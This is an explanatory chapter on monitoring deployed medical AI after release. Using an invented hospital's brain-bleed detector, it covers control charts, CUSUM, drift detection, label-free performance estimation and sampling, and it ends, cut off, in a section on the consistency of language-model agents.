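A detector with clean data and working input feeds can still start making more errors in use, so the hospital has to keep counting them. This is easiest when the correct answers arrive soon after the outputs. In the basic version of the invented hospital, a radiologist reads every scan, so staff can compare each month's detector flags with the radiologist's reports.

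### The monitoring plan

A monitoring plan states what the hospital measures, who checks it, how often, against which baseline, and what happens after an alarm. Dolin and colleagues cite a study in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Monitoring often consists of informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study.

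*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) tells UK departments to name one person responsible for monitoring. Departments should start by listing their AI tools, with each software version and the year it was installed. They should then check whether staff use each tool as intended, whether it processes the right scans promptly and whether its findings are accurate. The guidance leaves audit frequency, sample sizes and alarm levels to each department.

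Part of the invented hospital's plan might look like this:

| Measure | Who checks, and when | Baseline | Alarm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | Safety officer, monthly | 50 per 500 bleeds | More than 70 | A senior radiologist rereads the missed scans |
| False alerts | Safety officer, monthly | 475 per 9,500 clear scans | More than 538 | Compare scanners and software versions |
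| Scans with no answer | IT team, daily | About 3 | More than 9 | Check the image feed |

The baseline for missed bleeds is uncertain because the acceptance test put sensitivity between 87% and 93%, so the detector might normally miss anywhere from 35 to 65 bleeds a month. If the true figure had always been 60, a chart centred on 50 would eventually raise an alarm although nothing had changed. Six months of service add 3,000 bleeds and narrow the uncertainty in sensitivity to about one percentage point either way. The hospital can then update the baseline, but it should check the new figure against the original pass mark so that poor early performance does not become the accepted norm.

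How often to check performance depends on how large a drop the check must detect. If sensitivity suddenly fell to 50%, the detector would miss about 58 bleeds in a week instead of the usual 12, and a weekly count would reveal the problem long before a monthly count would. A small decline doesn't show in a single week's count, so detecting it requires larger totals.

### NIST AI 800-4

There are no generally accepted baselines or alarm levels for AI systems. NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, lists this among the main gaps in monitoring. Its evidence comes from 87 papers and from three workshops in April and May 2025, where more than 200 people from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed what they monitor and what stops them. Staff sorted the remarks and extracts by theme and arrived at six categories of monitoring:

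| Category | What it covers | Possible measure in the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Missed bleeds |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Minutes from scan to flag |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often radiologists open flagged scans first |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Unauthorised changes to settings |
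| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Children's scans processed against the intended use |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Waiting times in different patient groups |

Workshop participants wanted to know how far a measure could move from its baseline before somebody had to act. It was also unclear who should monitor and how often, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Participants described a lack of trusted standards and good ground truth, and some did not know what their organisation would do after finding an anomaly.

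NIST AI 800-4 surveys opinion, mainly about generative AI, and doesn't test any monitoring method. It is good evidence that practitioners lack guidance, but weaker evidence that the methods are missing. When true outcomes are known, control charts from manufacturing already provide a way to set alarm levels.

### Control charts

Even a stable detector can miss 44 bleeds one month and 57 the next. The limits on a control chart separate this ordinary variation from changes that probably have a specific cause, such as a new scanner. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a well-designed chart keeps false alarms below a rate chosen in advance and detects important changes as quickly as possible.

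With *n* bleeds a month and a miss rate *p*, the expected number of misses and its standard deviation are

expected misses = *n* × *p* = 500 × 0.10 = 50

standard deviation = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) = √45 = 6.7

The usual limits lie three standard deviations from the expected value, here at about 30 and 70. When a month has more or fewer bleeds, the hospital recalculates the limits with that month's *n*. A count below 30 also deserves attention, because it may mean radiologists have stopped recording misses.

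This chart detects large changes well but can take many months to detect small ones. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 12%, the detector will miss an average of 60 bleeds a month. The chance of more than 70 misses in any one month is only about 8%, so the chart takes about 13 months on average to signal. By then, the detector will have missed about 130 more bleeds than it would have at the old rate.

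### The cumulative sum method

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from 1954, detects small changes sooner by adding up the excess from month to month. The hospital first picks the change it most wants to catch, here 10 extra misses a month. Half of that, 5, becomes the allowance, which it subtracts each month so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. If *x*ₜ is the number of misses in month *t*, the running total is

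*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 50 − 5)

The total never drops below zero, so a long run of good months cannot offset a later decline. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit, here four standard deviations, or 26.8. In this invented run, the miss rate rises to 12% at the start of month 4:

| Month | Misses | Misses − 55 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 57 | +2 | 2 |
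| 3 | 48 | −7 | 0 |
| 4 | 62 | +7 | 7 |
| 5 | 58 | +3 | 10 |
| 6 | 66 | +11 | 21 |
| 7 | 54 | −1 | 20 |
| 8 | 61 | +6 | 26 |
| 9 | 60 | +5 | 31 (alarm) |

No month comes near 70, so the simple chart doesn't signal. The CUSUM signals in the sixth month after the change, which is its average time to detect a rise of this size. It also suggests when the rise began, because its total last left zero in month 4. Dividing the final total of 31 by the six months since then and adding back the 55 gives about 60 misses a month, which is the new level.

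The CUSUM detects small shifts faster than a three-sigma chart but is slightly slower with large ones. In the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a three-sigma chart needs 44 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a common CUSUM needs 10. For a shift of three standard deviations, the averages are 2.0 and 2.6. Many users therefore run both charts.

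The chapter also describes a "head start" for use after a repair, when the fault may still be present. The running total starts at half the limit instead of zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average gap between false alarms shrinks only from 465 observations to 430.

### Speed against false alarms

Any chart can be made faster by lowering its limit, at the price of more false alarms. The approximate averages below assume 500 bleeds every month and misses that are independent of one another:

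| Rule | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70 misses (three sigma) | 45 years | 13 months |
| More than 63 misses (two sigma) | 3 years | 3 months |
| CUSUM, limit 26.8 | 100 years | 6 months |
| CUSUM, limit 18 | 20 years | 4 months |

For this change, both CUSUM rules outperform the three-sigma chart, and the one with a limit of 26.8 is both faster and gives fewer false alarms. The two-sigma chart is the fastest. One false alarm in three years may be tolerable for a single chart, but a hospital with 30 such charts would have nearly one a month, and staff might stop investigating the alarms.

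A manager without a control chart might test every month whether the miss rate differs from 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. Each test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, over a year and 71% over two years. Pooling all the data since release and retesting the total each month makes this chance grow more slowly, but it still rises with each test.

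Sequential tests solve this by setting the chance of a false alarm over a whole period. A crude version divides the 5% among 12 monthly tests, giving each about 0.4%. This keeps the overall chance within 5% but detects real changes more slowly than necessary. In a better version, the hospital simulates thousands of years in which the miss rate stays at 10%, records the highest CUSUM total in each, and chooses a limit that only about 5% of the years exceed. In the example, that limit is about 18.

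In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) set their limits on the same principle. They simulated a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days and allowed each monitoring method a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

### Watching many subgroups

An overall count can hide a decline on one scanner or in one group of patients, so the hospital may want a chart for each scanner and group. Suppose it monitors 20 subgroups, and each chart has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a month. If the charts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, so this would happen once every five or six months on average. Reducing that chance to 1% would require lowering the chance for each chart to 0.05%, which would make every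 chart slower to detect a real decline.

Small subgroups are also hard to monitor because they contain few errors. The older scanner images 50 bleeds a month, and the detector would miss 5 of them at its normal 10% miss rate. A rise to 12% adds one miss a month, and a three-sigma chart would take about six years on average to signal it. But if the detector began missing 30% of these bleeds, the chart would usually signal in the first month. Subgroup charts are therefore useful mainly for detecting serious failures.

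The sensible compromise is to choose a few subgroups in advance where there is reason to worry, and to give them most of the allowance for false alarms. An alarm in any other subgroup can prompt a check of the next month's data before anyone acts. Feng and colleagues caution that subgroup monitoring works well only if the chosen groups overlap with the patients affected.

### When alerts change the outcomes

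Error counts are misleading when a system's output changes the outcomes used to score it. In the readmission example, staff may arrange early follow-up appointments for patients the model flags as high risk. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return to hospital without follow-up, and follow-up prevents half of those returns. Only 20 patients come back, so the measured positive predictive value is 20% when it should be 40%. A control chart could raise an alarm because staff had acted on correct predictions.

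When Feng and colleagues ignored this effect, monitoring became erratic. The unadjusted chart signaled fastest when the model deteriorated for all patients, partly because the measured predictive value had already dropped when the model came into use. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

Whether the detector flags a scan can affect whether radiologists record a bleed that is there. In the earlier example of automation bias, radiologists overlooked 10 of the 50 bleeds that the detector missed, so their reports revealed only 40 misses. If the detector later misses 60 and the radiologists, now more trusting, overlook 20 of them, the reports still reveal 40 and the chart shows no change. The Royal College of Radiologists advises that a department looking only for change may not need full expert review of the ground truth, provided it always uses the same method. This example shows a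 limit of that advice, because radiologists can apply the same method less reliably as they come to trust the detector more.

One remedy is to decide at random which flagged patients get the intervention. Suppose 80 of the 100 flagged patients get follow-up and 20 do not, and 8 of those 20 return to hospital. Each flagged patient had a one-in-five chance of no follow-up, so each of the 8 stands for five patients. The estimate is 8/0.2, or 40 returns per 100 patients, which is correct. But follow-up would have prevented about four of the 8 returns, and with only 20 patients the estimate has a margin of error of 21 percentage points. A hospital would struggle to justify withholding an intervention that clearly works.

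Another option is to estimate each patient's chance of follow-up from past records. This works only if the records contain the reasons for treatment and some patients of every kind go untreated. Feng and colleagues note that the second condition is more likely to fail when the algorithm is accurate.

Another option is to monitor only patients who received standard care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) finds that this approach has the most statistical power when treatment doesn't exclude the patients for whom the model has become much worse. If the model starts failing on patients who nearly always get follow-up, the chart will have little data on them.

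In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the fastest method that accounted for treatment checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any monitored group. It worked about equally well with and without randomisation. But its alarms are harder to interpret because they may reflect poor calibration that was there from the start.

### Random audits of unflagged cases

If the hospital stops reading unflagged scans, it needs to audit a random sample of them, as Nash and colleagues suggest. They point out that waiting for reports of harm is not enough, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. The radiologists should not know which scans are part of the audit, or they may read them more carefully than usual.

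Auditing 1,000 unflagged scans a month would take radiologists 50 hours, at three minutes a scan, and would find only five or six that show bleeding, because only 50 of the 9,075 unflagged scans each month do. A three-sigma chart of the results would take about three months on average to detect a doubling of the miss rate, and between four and five years to detect a rise from 10% to 12%. Estimating the number of misses to within a fifth would require auditing about 17,400 scans, or nearly two months of unflagged scans.

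Error counts in real use can be small. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports on three detectors used in a city's radiology service over more than 15 months. One missed 15 brain bleeds in 1,200 scans, or about one a month. Even if that rate doubled, the change would be hard to distinguish from chance for some time.

The hospital can learn more from the same hours of reading by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among scans that scored just below the decision threshold. It must then record each scan's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, as in the follow-up example. Even so, a random audit mainly guards against large failures, and a hospital that needs to notice small ones has to keep reading most of its scans.

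### What monitoring has detected

The Mayo Clinic has a monitoring programme for its 17 algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software emails IT staff daily about technical failures, the team examines control charts and other figures weekly, and each algorithm has an annual review with feedback from its users. Cook and colleagues write that before the programme began in earnest in 2024, radiologists were often the ones to report missing results.

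The weekly charts showed a sudden peak in the use of one algorithm, which the team traced to a new user who was approving its results by mistake. They also showed that a prostate algorithm had stopped receiving images after a change in the technical systems. The clinic already used an alternative model for other cases, so it retired the prostate algorithm.

The charts were less successful with the artery algorithm that failed on images from new CT scanners. Its monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but its running average stayed below 5%, and the team found the cause only at the annual review. A running average dilutes recent failures with older, better months. A CUSUM avoids this by returning to zero whenever performance is normal. When the algorithm failed, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to produce the outlines from scratch, compared with 19 minutes when they could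 correct its version. The programme mainly tracks use, failures and changes in inputs, rather than the accuracy of the outputs.

In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) examined the errors of a commercial bleeding detector on 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices. They used a language model to extract the findings from the radiology reports. The odds of a false alert were about seven times as high on one manufacturer's scanners, and nearly four times as high when the image contained artefacts. Radiologists established the ground truth for only 200 randomly chosen cases, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The study was retrospective, but a hospital that charted false alerts by scanner could find such a pattern while it was still affecting patients.

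Counting how often an AI tool flags cases can reveal a serious fault before anyone has checked the outcomes. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where the share of women a tool marked for recall tripled to nearly 50% after a routine upgrade to the mammography software changed the contrast and processing of the images. A new decision threshold brought the recall rate back to the expected level, and the tool still found most cancers.

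Some changes in the data matter less than others. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, monitors the inputs to a model that predicts which chronically ill patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023 its software detected a shift in the results of one blood test, according to *A global log for medical AI* (2025). Clalit then reran the model on data up to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shift. The paper suggests that the same shift in a more important input could have affected the predictions, which implies that the shift in the blood test had little effect.

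## Monitoring performance when the true outcomes are late or missing

Control charts of errors need confirmed outcomes, which may arrive too late to prevent harm. Suppose a diagnosis in the invented hospital counts as ground truth only after two senior specialists confirm it, and they are three months behind. If the detector deteriorated in January, the charts would not start to show it until April. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the barriers to monitoring, and one participant in their workshops asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?"

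In the meantime, the hospital has the scans and the detector's outputs, and perhaps enough specialist time to read a few hundred scans early. The scans and outputs can show that something has changed, but to find out whether the detector has become less accurate, the hospital needs either an assumption about the change or some new labels.

### Detecting a change in inputs or outputs

The population stability index (PSI), a measure used in credit scoring, expresses how far the mix of cases has moved. If *p* is a group's share of the baseline and *q* is its share now, then

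PSI = sum over all groups of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* / *p*)

Here the invented hospital's patients have become older:

| Age | Baseline share | Share now | Contribution to PSI | False alerts among clear scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 25% | 15% | 0.051 | 2% |
| 50 to 69 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 4% |
| 70 and over | 25% | 35% | 0.034 | 10% |

The PSI is 0.085. Under the usual convention, given in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. But if bleeding is equally common at all ages, false alerts rise from 475 to 551 per 9,500 clear scans, above the hospital's alarm level of 538. A harmless shift can produce a much higher PSI. If two scanners each produced half the scans and one now produces 80%, the PSI is 0.42, even if the detector works equally well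 on both.

The review also cites criticism that the fixed limits ignore the number of cases and groups. With *k* groups, *n* old cases and *m* new ones, chance alone produces a PSI of about (*k* − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*). For ten groups and 100 scans in each sample, that is 0.18, which counts as a small change under the convention.

For a continuous measurement such as image brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids the need to choose groups. At each brightness level, it compares the share of old scans at or below that level with the share of new ones. The largest gap between the two shares is *D*, and the change is statistically significant at the 5% level if

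*D* > 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

Suppose a routine service makes one scanner's images slightly darker, so that 52% of new scans fall below the old median instead of 50%, and this gap of 0.02 is the largest between the two distributions. With 1,000 scans in each sample, the limit is 0.061, so the shift is not significant. With 10,000, the limit is 0.019, so the same shift is significant, although the detector may work exactly as before. Significance means only that a change is probably real, and in large samples even trivial changes are significant. The hospital can set a better alarm level by comparing ordinary months with one another and choosing a value of *D* that they rarely exceed.

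Both methods check one measurement at a time. If older patients used to go to one scanner and younger patients to another, and the hospital swaps them, both methods miss the change because the age mix and the scanner mix stay the same. A classifier trained to tell old data from new can detect it. The hospital marks each scan's record as "old" or "new", trains the classifier on half the records and tests it on the rest. The further its AUROC rises above 0.5, the more clearly the two periods differ. The inputs the classifier relies on most may point to the cause, but that cause may be trivial. For example, a new software version number in the image files would be enough to produce an AUROC of 1.

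Outputs are often more informative than inputs, because they reflect only the changes that the detector responds to. The simplest check is to count the alerts, but two changes can cancel out and leave the count the same. If bleeding fell from 5% of scans to 2% while specificity fell from 95% to 92.4%, the detector would still flag 925 scans a month, but the share of alerts that were correct would fall from 49% to 19%.

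None of these tests can detect a change in the correct answer for the same scan, as with the guideline on tiny bleeds described earlier. Even when a test detects a shift, the result is a poor guide to the effect on performance, according to *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025).

### Estimating performance from the system's own confidence

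If a system is well calibrated, its stated probabilities can stand in for the missing outcomes. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, use them to estimate sensitivity, positive predictive value and other measures. In the invented hospital, the method would work like this:

1. On past scans with confirmed outcomes, compare the stated probabilities with how often bleeding occurred, and correct them where they differ. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) does something similar by sorting confidence scores into bands and recording how often the system was right in each.
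2. Add up the corrected probabilities of this month's flagged scans. If 800 flagged scans have probabilities that sum to 360, about 360 of the alerts are correct.
3. Subtract to get the false alerts, here 440.
4. Add up the probabilities of the unflagged scans. If these sum to 60, the detector has missed about 60 bleeds.
5. Calculate the measures. Positive predictive value is 360/800, or 45%, and sensitivity is 360/420, or 86%.

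The method also gives confidence intervals. In simulations with calibrated scores, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time or slightly more.

This method works when the detector stays calibrated when the data change. If a noisier scanner makes bleeds harder to see and the detector gives those scans suitably uncertain probabilities, estimated sensitivity falls along with true sensitivity. The method fails when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. After the new guideline on tiny bleeds, the detector's probabilities still sum to 500 bleeds a month and the estimate stays at 90%, although the true sensitivity is 80%. A better statistical method cannot correct this error, because the unlabelled scans contain no information about the new guideline.

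Small calibration errors can also have a large effect on estimated sensitivity. In a normal month, the 9,075 unflagged scans have an average predicted probability of a bleed of 0.55%, which implies 50 missed bleeds. If the true average is 1.1%, the model misses 100 bleeds and its sensitivity is 82% instead of 90%, but overall accuracy changes by only half a percentage point.

Some methods depend less on the stated probabilities being accurate. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) includes one such method in its comparison. It estimates current accuracy by adding the change in average confidence to past accuracy. If the detector was right on 95% of past scans and its average confidence has since dropped by 3 percentage points, the estimated accuracy is 92%.

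Another approach corrects the system's calibration first. Białek and colleagues train a classifier to tell old cases from new and use it to weight the old ones, whose outcomes are known. With equal numbers of old and new cases, the weight is *h*/(1 − *h*), where *h* is the classifier's probability that the case is new. An old case with *h* = 0.75 therefore counts three times. They recalibrate the system on the weighted cases and then add up the probabilities as before. In tests on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models from US census data, their method estimated accuracy, F1 and AUROC more closely than every rival method.

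Like the earlier reweighting by scanner type, this method cannot make up for patients who are absent from the old data. It also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most research makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from. The paper considers cases where the population changes and data faults appear at the same time.

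*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) addresses another weakness of these methods, their reliance on the outputs of the system being evaluated. It combines those outputs with the predictions of an outside general-purpose model, then measures how closely the system agrees with the combination. This improved the estimates across several datasets, but the system and the outside model could still make the same mistake.

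### How accurate the estimates are

Three comparisons from 2025 and 2026 show how much the errors vary. Kivimäki and colleagues estimated performance from 500 cases at a time, using eight tabular datasets on subjects such as income and hospital readmission. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect three conditions on chest X-rays from one of three collections, then tested them on all three collections. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrated each class of image separately and averaged several estimates. Their classification tests covered everyday objects and skin lesions, under 197 kinds of shift.

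| Comparison | Average error for accuracy, in percentage points | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kivimäki and colleagues | At most 0.4 on familiar data; 0.05 to 31.6 on shifted data | Positive predictive value: 0.4 to 37.5 on shifted data |
| Flühmann and colleagues | 0.7 on familiar data; 5 on other collections | Simple addition of probabilities failed badly for positive predictive value |
| Li and colleagues | 3.1 (best earlier method: 4.9) | Sensitivity: 15.8; positive predictive value: 24.1 |

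An estimate of sensitivity with an error of 16 points cannot distinguish a detector that finds 90% of bleeds from one that finds 80%. The estimates can also miss a large drop in accuracy. The error of 31.6 points came from data on an online learning tool, where a model's accuracy fell from 94% to 59% after the shift. Its confidence barely fell, so the estimate would have stayed at about 90%. Across the eight datasets, the error in estimated accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the calibration error, but a hospital cannot measure the calibration error on new cases without the missing outcomes.

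Flühmann and colleagues got their best results with separate confidence cut-offs for flagged and unflagged images. In the invented hospital, where 49% of alerts are normally correct, the cut-off for flagged scans would be the confidence level that 49% of past alerts exceeded. If only 40% of this month's alerts exceed it, the estimated positive predictive value is 40%. But every method they tested performed poorly when they changed how common a disease was. They also added white bars to X-rays, mostly ones showing disease, so that the model learned to rely on the bars. When they weakened the link between the bars and disease in the test images, the estimates fell along with performance but were still too high.

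Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that simply averaging a system's confidence often estimated its accuracy better than more complex methods did, but that the ranking of methods depended heavily on the case. The invented hospital can test the methods on its own data by checking January's estimates against the outcomes confirmed in April. Good results would support using a method for similar changes, but not for a new disease or guideline.

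### Buying a few labels

Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample of new cases when a shift is severe. If the specialists can read 500 scans early, the simplest choice is a random sample. It would contain about 25 bleeds, and the detector would have missed two or three of them, so the margin of error for sensitivity would be about 12 points.

Targeted sampling, suggested earlier for audits of unflagged scans, can make better use of the same readings. The hospital divides the month's scans into groups, draws scans at random within each, and gives every scan a weight equal to the group's size divided by the number read:

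| Group | Scans | Read | Weight | Bleeds found | Estimated bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 925 | 50 | 18.5 | 24 | 444 |
| Unflagged, probability 1% to 10% | 1,000 | 250 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Unflagged, probability below 1% | 8,075 | 200 | 40.4 | 0 | 0 |

Without weights, the detector seems to have caught 24 of 34 bleeds, or 71%. With them, the estimate is 444 of 484, or 92%, close to the true 90%. The weights make the estimated counts unbiased, so they would be correct on average over many samples, but the estimate from any single sample can still be wrong. If the last group really contains 10 bleeds, a sample of 200 would include any of them only about one time in five, and finding just one would lower the estimated sensitivity to 85%.

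Targeting reduces the typical error in the estimated number of missed bleeds from about 31 to 23, when the true number is 50. A random sample would need about 900 scans to be as accurate.

Every scan must have some chance of selection, including those in the last group, even though it contains so few bleeds. If the hospital skipped that group, it would never see the scans that the detector got wrong with high confidence, and these could become common after a change in equipment or guidelines. A random sample is better when nobody knows what has changed, while targeted sampling suits a specific question, such as how many bleeds the detector misses.

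Outcomes that arrive on their own are rarely a random sample. If patients who had surgery are the first to get a confirmed diagnosis, early results will mostly come from large bleeds that are easy to detect. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that people in high-income areas may be more likely to have a known outcome because they can attend medical appointments more easily. It shows how to estimate each person's chance of having a known outcome and weight the results accordingly. As in the earlier follow-up example, this requires data on the factors that affect whose outcome is known.

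The same paper combines labels with the predictions for unlabelled cases. Suppose the detector's probabilities imply 500 bleeds among the month's 10,000 scans. In a random sample of 1,000, they imply 50 bleeds, but the specialists find 70. That is 20 too few per 1,000 scans, or 200 over the month, so the corrected estimate is 700. The labels correct the bias in the probabilities, and using both can give a more precise estimate than using the labels alone.

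Stronger assumptions can further reduce the number of labels needed. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) reported accurate estimates from as few as 10 labels by assuming a statistical model of the confidence scores. A hospital would find it hard to check such an assumption with only 10 labels.

### A falling measure without a worse detector

Even when outcomes do arrive, a falling measure can be misleading. Rarer bleeding lowers positive predictive value, as in the earlier example of the trauma centre. A loss of specificity can produce the same fall:

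| | Before | Bleeding falls from 5% to 2% | Specificity falls to 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Correct alerts | 450 | 180 | 450 |
| False alerts | 475 | 490 | 1,225 |
| Total alerts | 925 | 670 | 1,675 |
| Positive predictive value | 49% | 27% | 27% |

The total number of alerts, which the hospital knows immediately, helps to separate the two explanations. If sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the hospital can also work out how common bleeding is:

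share of scans with bleeding = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

This gives 2% with 670 alerts and about 14% with 1,675. The hospital could check the 14% against the number of patients admitted with bleeding. If that number had not risen, lower specificity would be the more likely explanation.

When bleeding becomes rarer, the hospital may need a new decision threshold, but it does not need a new detector. If the detector's probabilities were calibrated when 5% of scans showed bleeding and only 2% now do, the odds of bleeding for any given score are 0.39 times what they were. A stated probability of 10% then corresponds to a real probability of about 4%. To keep flagging only scans with a real probability above 10%, the hospital would have to raise the threshold to a stated 22%. This calculation assumes that bleeds and clear scans look the same as before.

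A different way of counting can also lower measured performance. For the second version of Epic's sepsis model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a positive predictive value of 14.5% when each hospital stay counts once, but 4% when every prediction counts. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second would see a sharp fall even though the model had not changed.

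### The sepsis alert switched off in 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the first version of Epic's sepsis alert. Nurses had been reporting that there were too many alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems, including Michigan's. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

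Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the change. If the hospitals had lost only patients who triggered no alerts, the share of patients triggering alerts would have risen to 14% and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. The additional 410 alerts a day suggest that the hospitals were also admitting sicker patients or patients with a different illness.

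It is less clear whether the model had become less accurate. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, which cannot be detected from the model's confidence. However, Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures cannot confirm this explanation. They add that even accurate alerts might not have been suitable, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

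Pausing the alert was therefore reasonable even without confirmed outcomes, since the staff were overloaded and the usual response might not fit the new patients. A simple chart of the share of patients triggering alerts could have given an earlier warning. Across the 24 hospitals, that share had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the first cases, then rose to 11% one week after them and 15% after two weeks. The number of alerts was less useful at first, because it hardly changed in the first week while the number of patients was falling.

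### Choosing the next check

Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to look for changes in technology, in patients and their setting, and in behaviour, and to make it easy for clinicians to report concerns. In the invented hospital, the next check could depend on the signal:

| Signal | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Several inputs jump on the same day | A broken feed or a software update | Run the input checks and ask the IT team what changed |
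| Inputs drift but the share of scans flagged is steady | A harmless shift, or changes that cancel out | Label scans from the groups that have grown |
| More alerts, with outcomes unknown | More bleeding, or more false alerts | Have a specialist read 100 flagged scans, and limit alerts if staff cannot cope |
| Lower positive predictive value and fewer alerts | Rarer bleeding | Calculate the expected value and review the threshold |
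| Lower positive predictive value and more alerts | Lower specificity | Compare false alerts by scanner, software version and age |
| Lower estimated performance | Harder scans, or lost calibration | Label a random sample and compare the outcomes with the stated probabilities |
| Staff report strange outputs, or there is a new guideline or disease | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes | Label recent scans by the current definition, and consider suspending the detector until the results are in |

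## Monitoring language models and AI agents

The bleeding detector gives one of two answers, so staff can count its errors once they know the outcomes. A language model produces free text. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a search function or a booking system. Suppose the invented hospital adds a follow-up agent that reads finished radiology reports, finds those that recommend another scan, books the appointment and writes to the patient.

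A correct letter can take many forms, so staff cannot score it by matching it to a stored answer. The agent may also handle the same report differently on two occasions. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero removes the deliberate randomness from its choice of words, but answers can still vary with rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the supplier's servers (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). The supplier can also change the model, and participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues found it hard to keep up with rapid releases. A single booking may take dozens of steps, and a mistake in an early one can spoil the rest.

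### Average success and consistency

If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it succeeds in five out of five only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Independence fails when some tasks are harder than others. The table compares two invented agents that each process 100 reports five times:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of failure | Fails on any report 10% of the time | Always fails on the same 10 reports |
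| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Reports handled correctly all five times | About 59 | 90 |

If the hospital ran agent A five times on each report and took the majority answer before booking anything, it would get the right answer 99% of the time. Repetition would not help agent B, but the hospital could learn which reports that agent fails on and give those to staff.

To measure consistency, the hospital runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, all succeeded is

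C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With five successes in six runs, single-try success is 83%, but the chance that four runs all succeed is 5/15, or 33%.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. All of them had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They measured consistency on a task with success rate *p* as (2*p* − 1)², which is 0.64 at a 90% success rate and zero at 50%. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum, so the measure is useful only alongside average success.

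*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times without tools. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

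The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. The last column below shows what the strict score would be if all 16 answers were independent and equally likely to be right:

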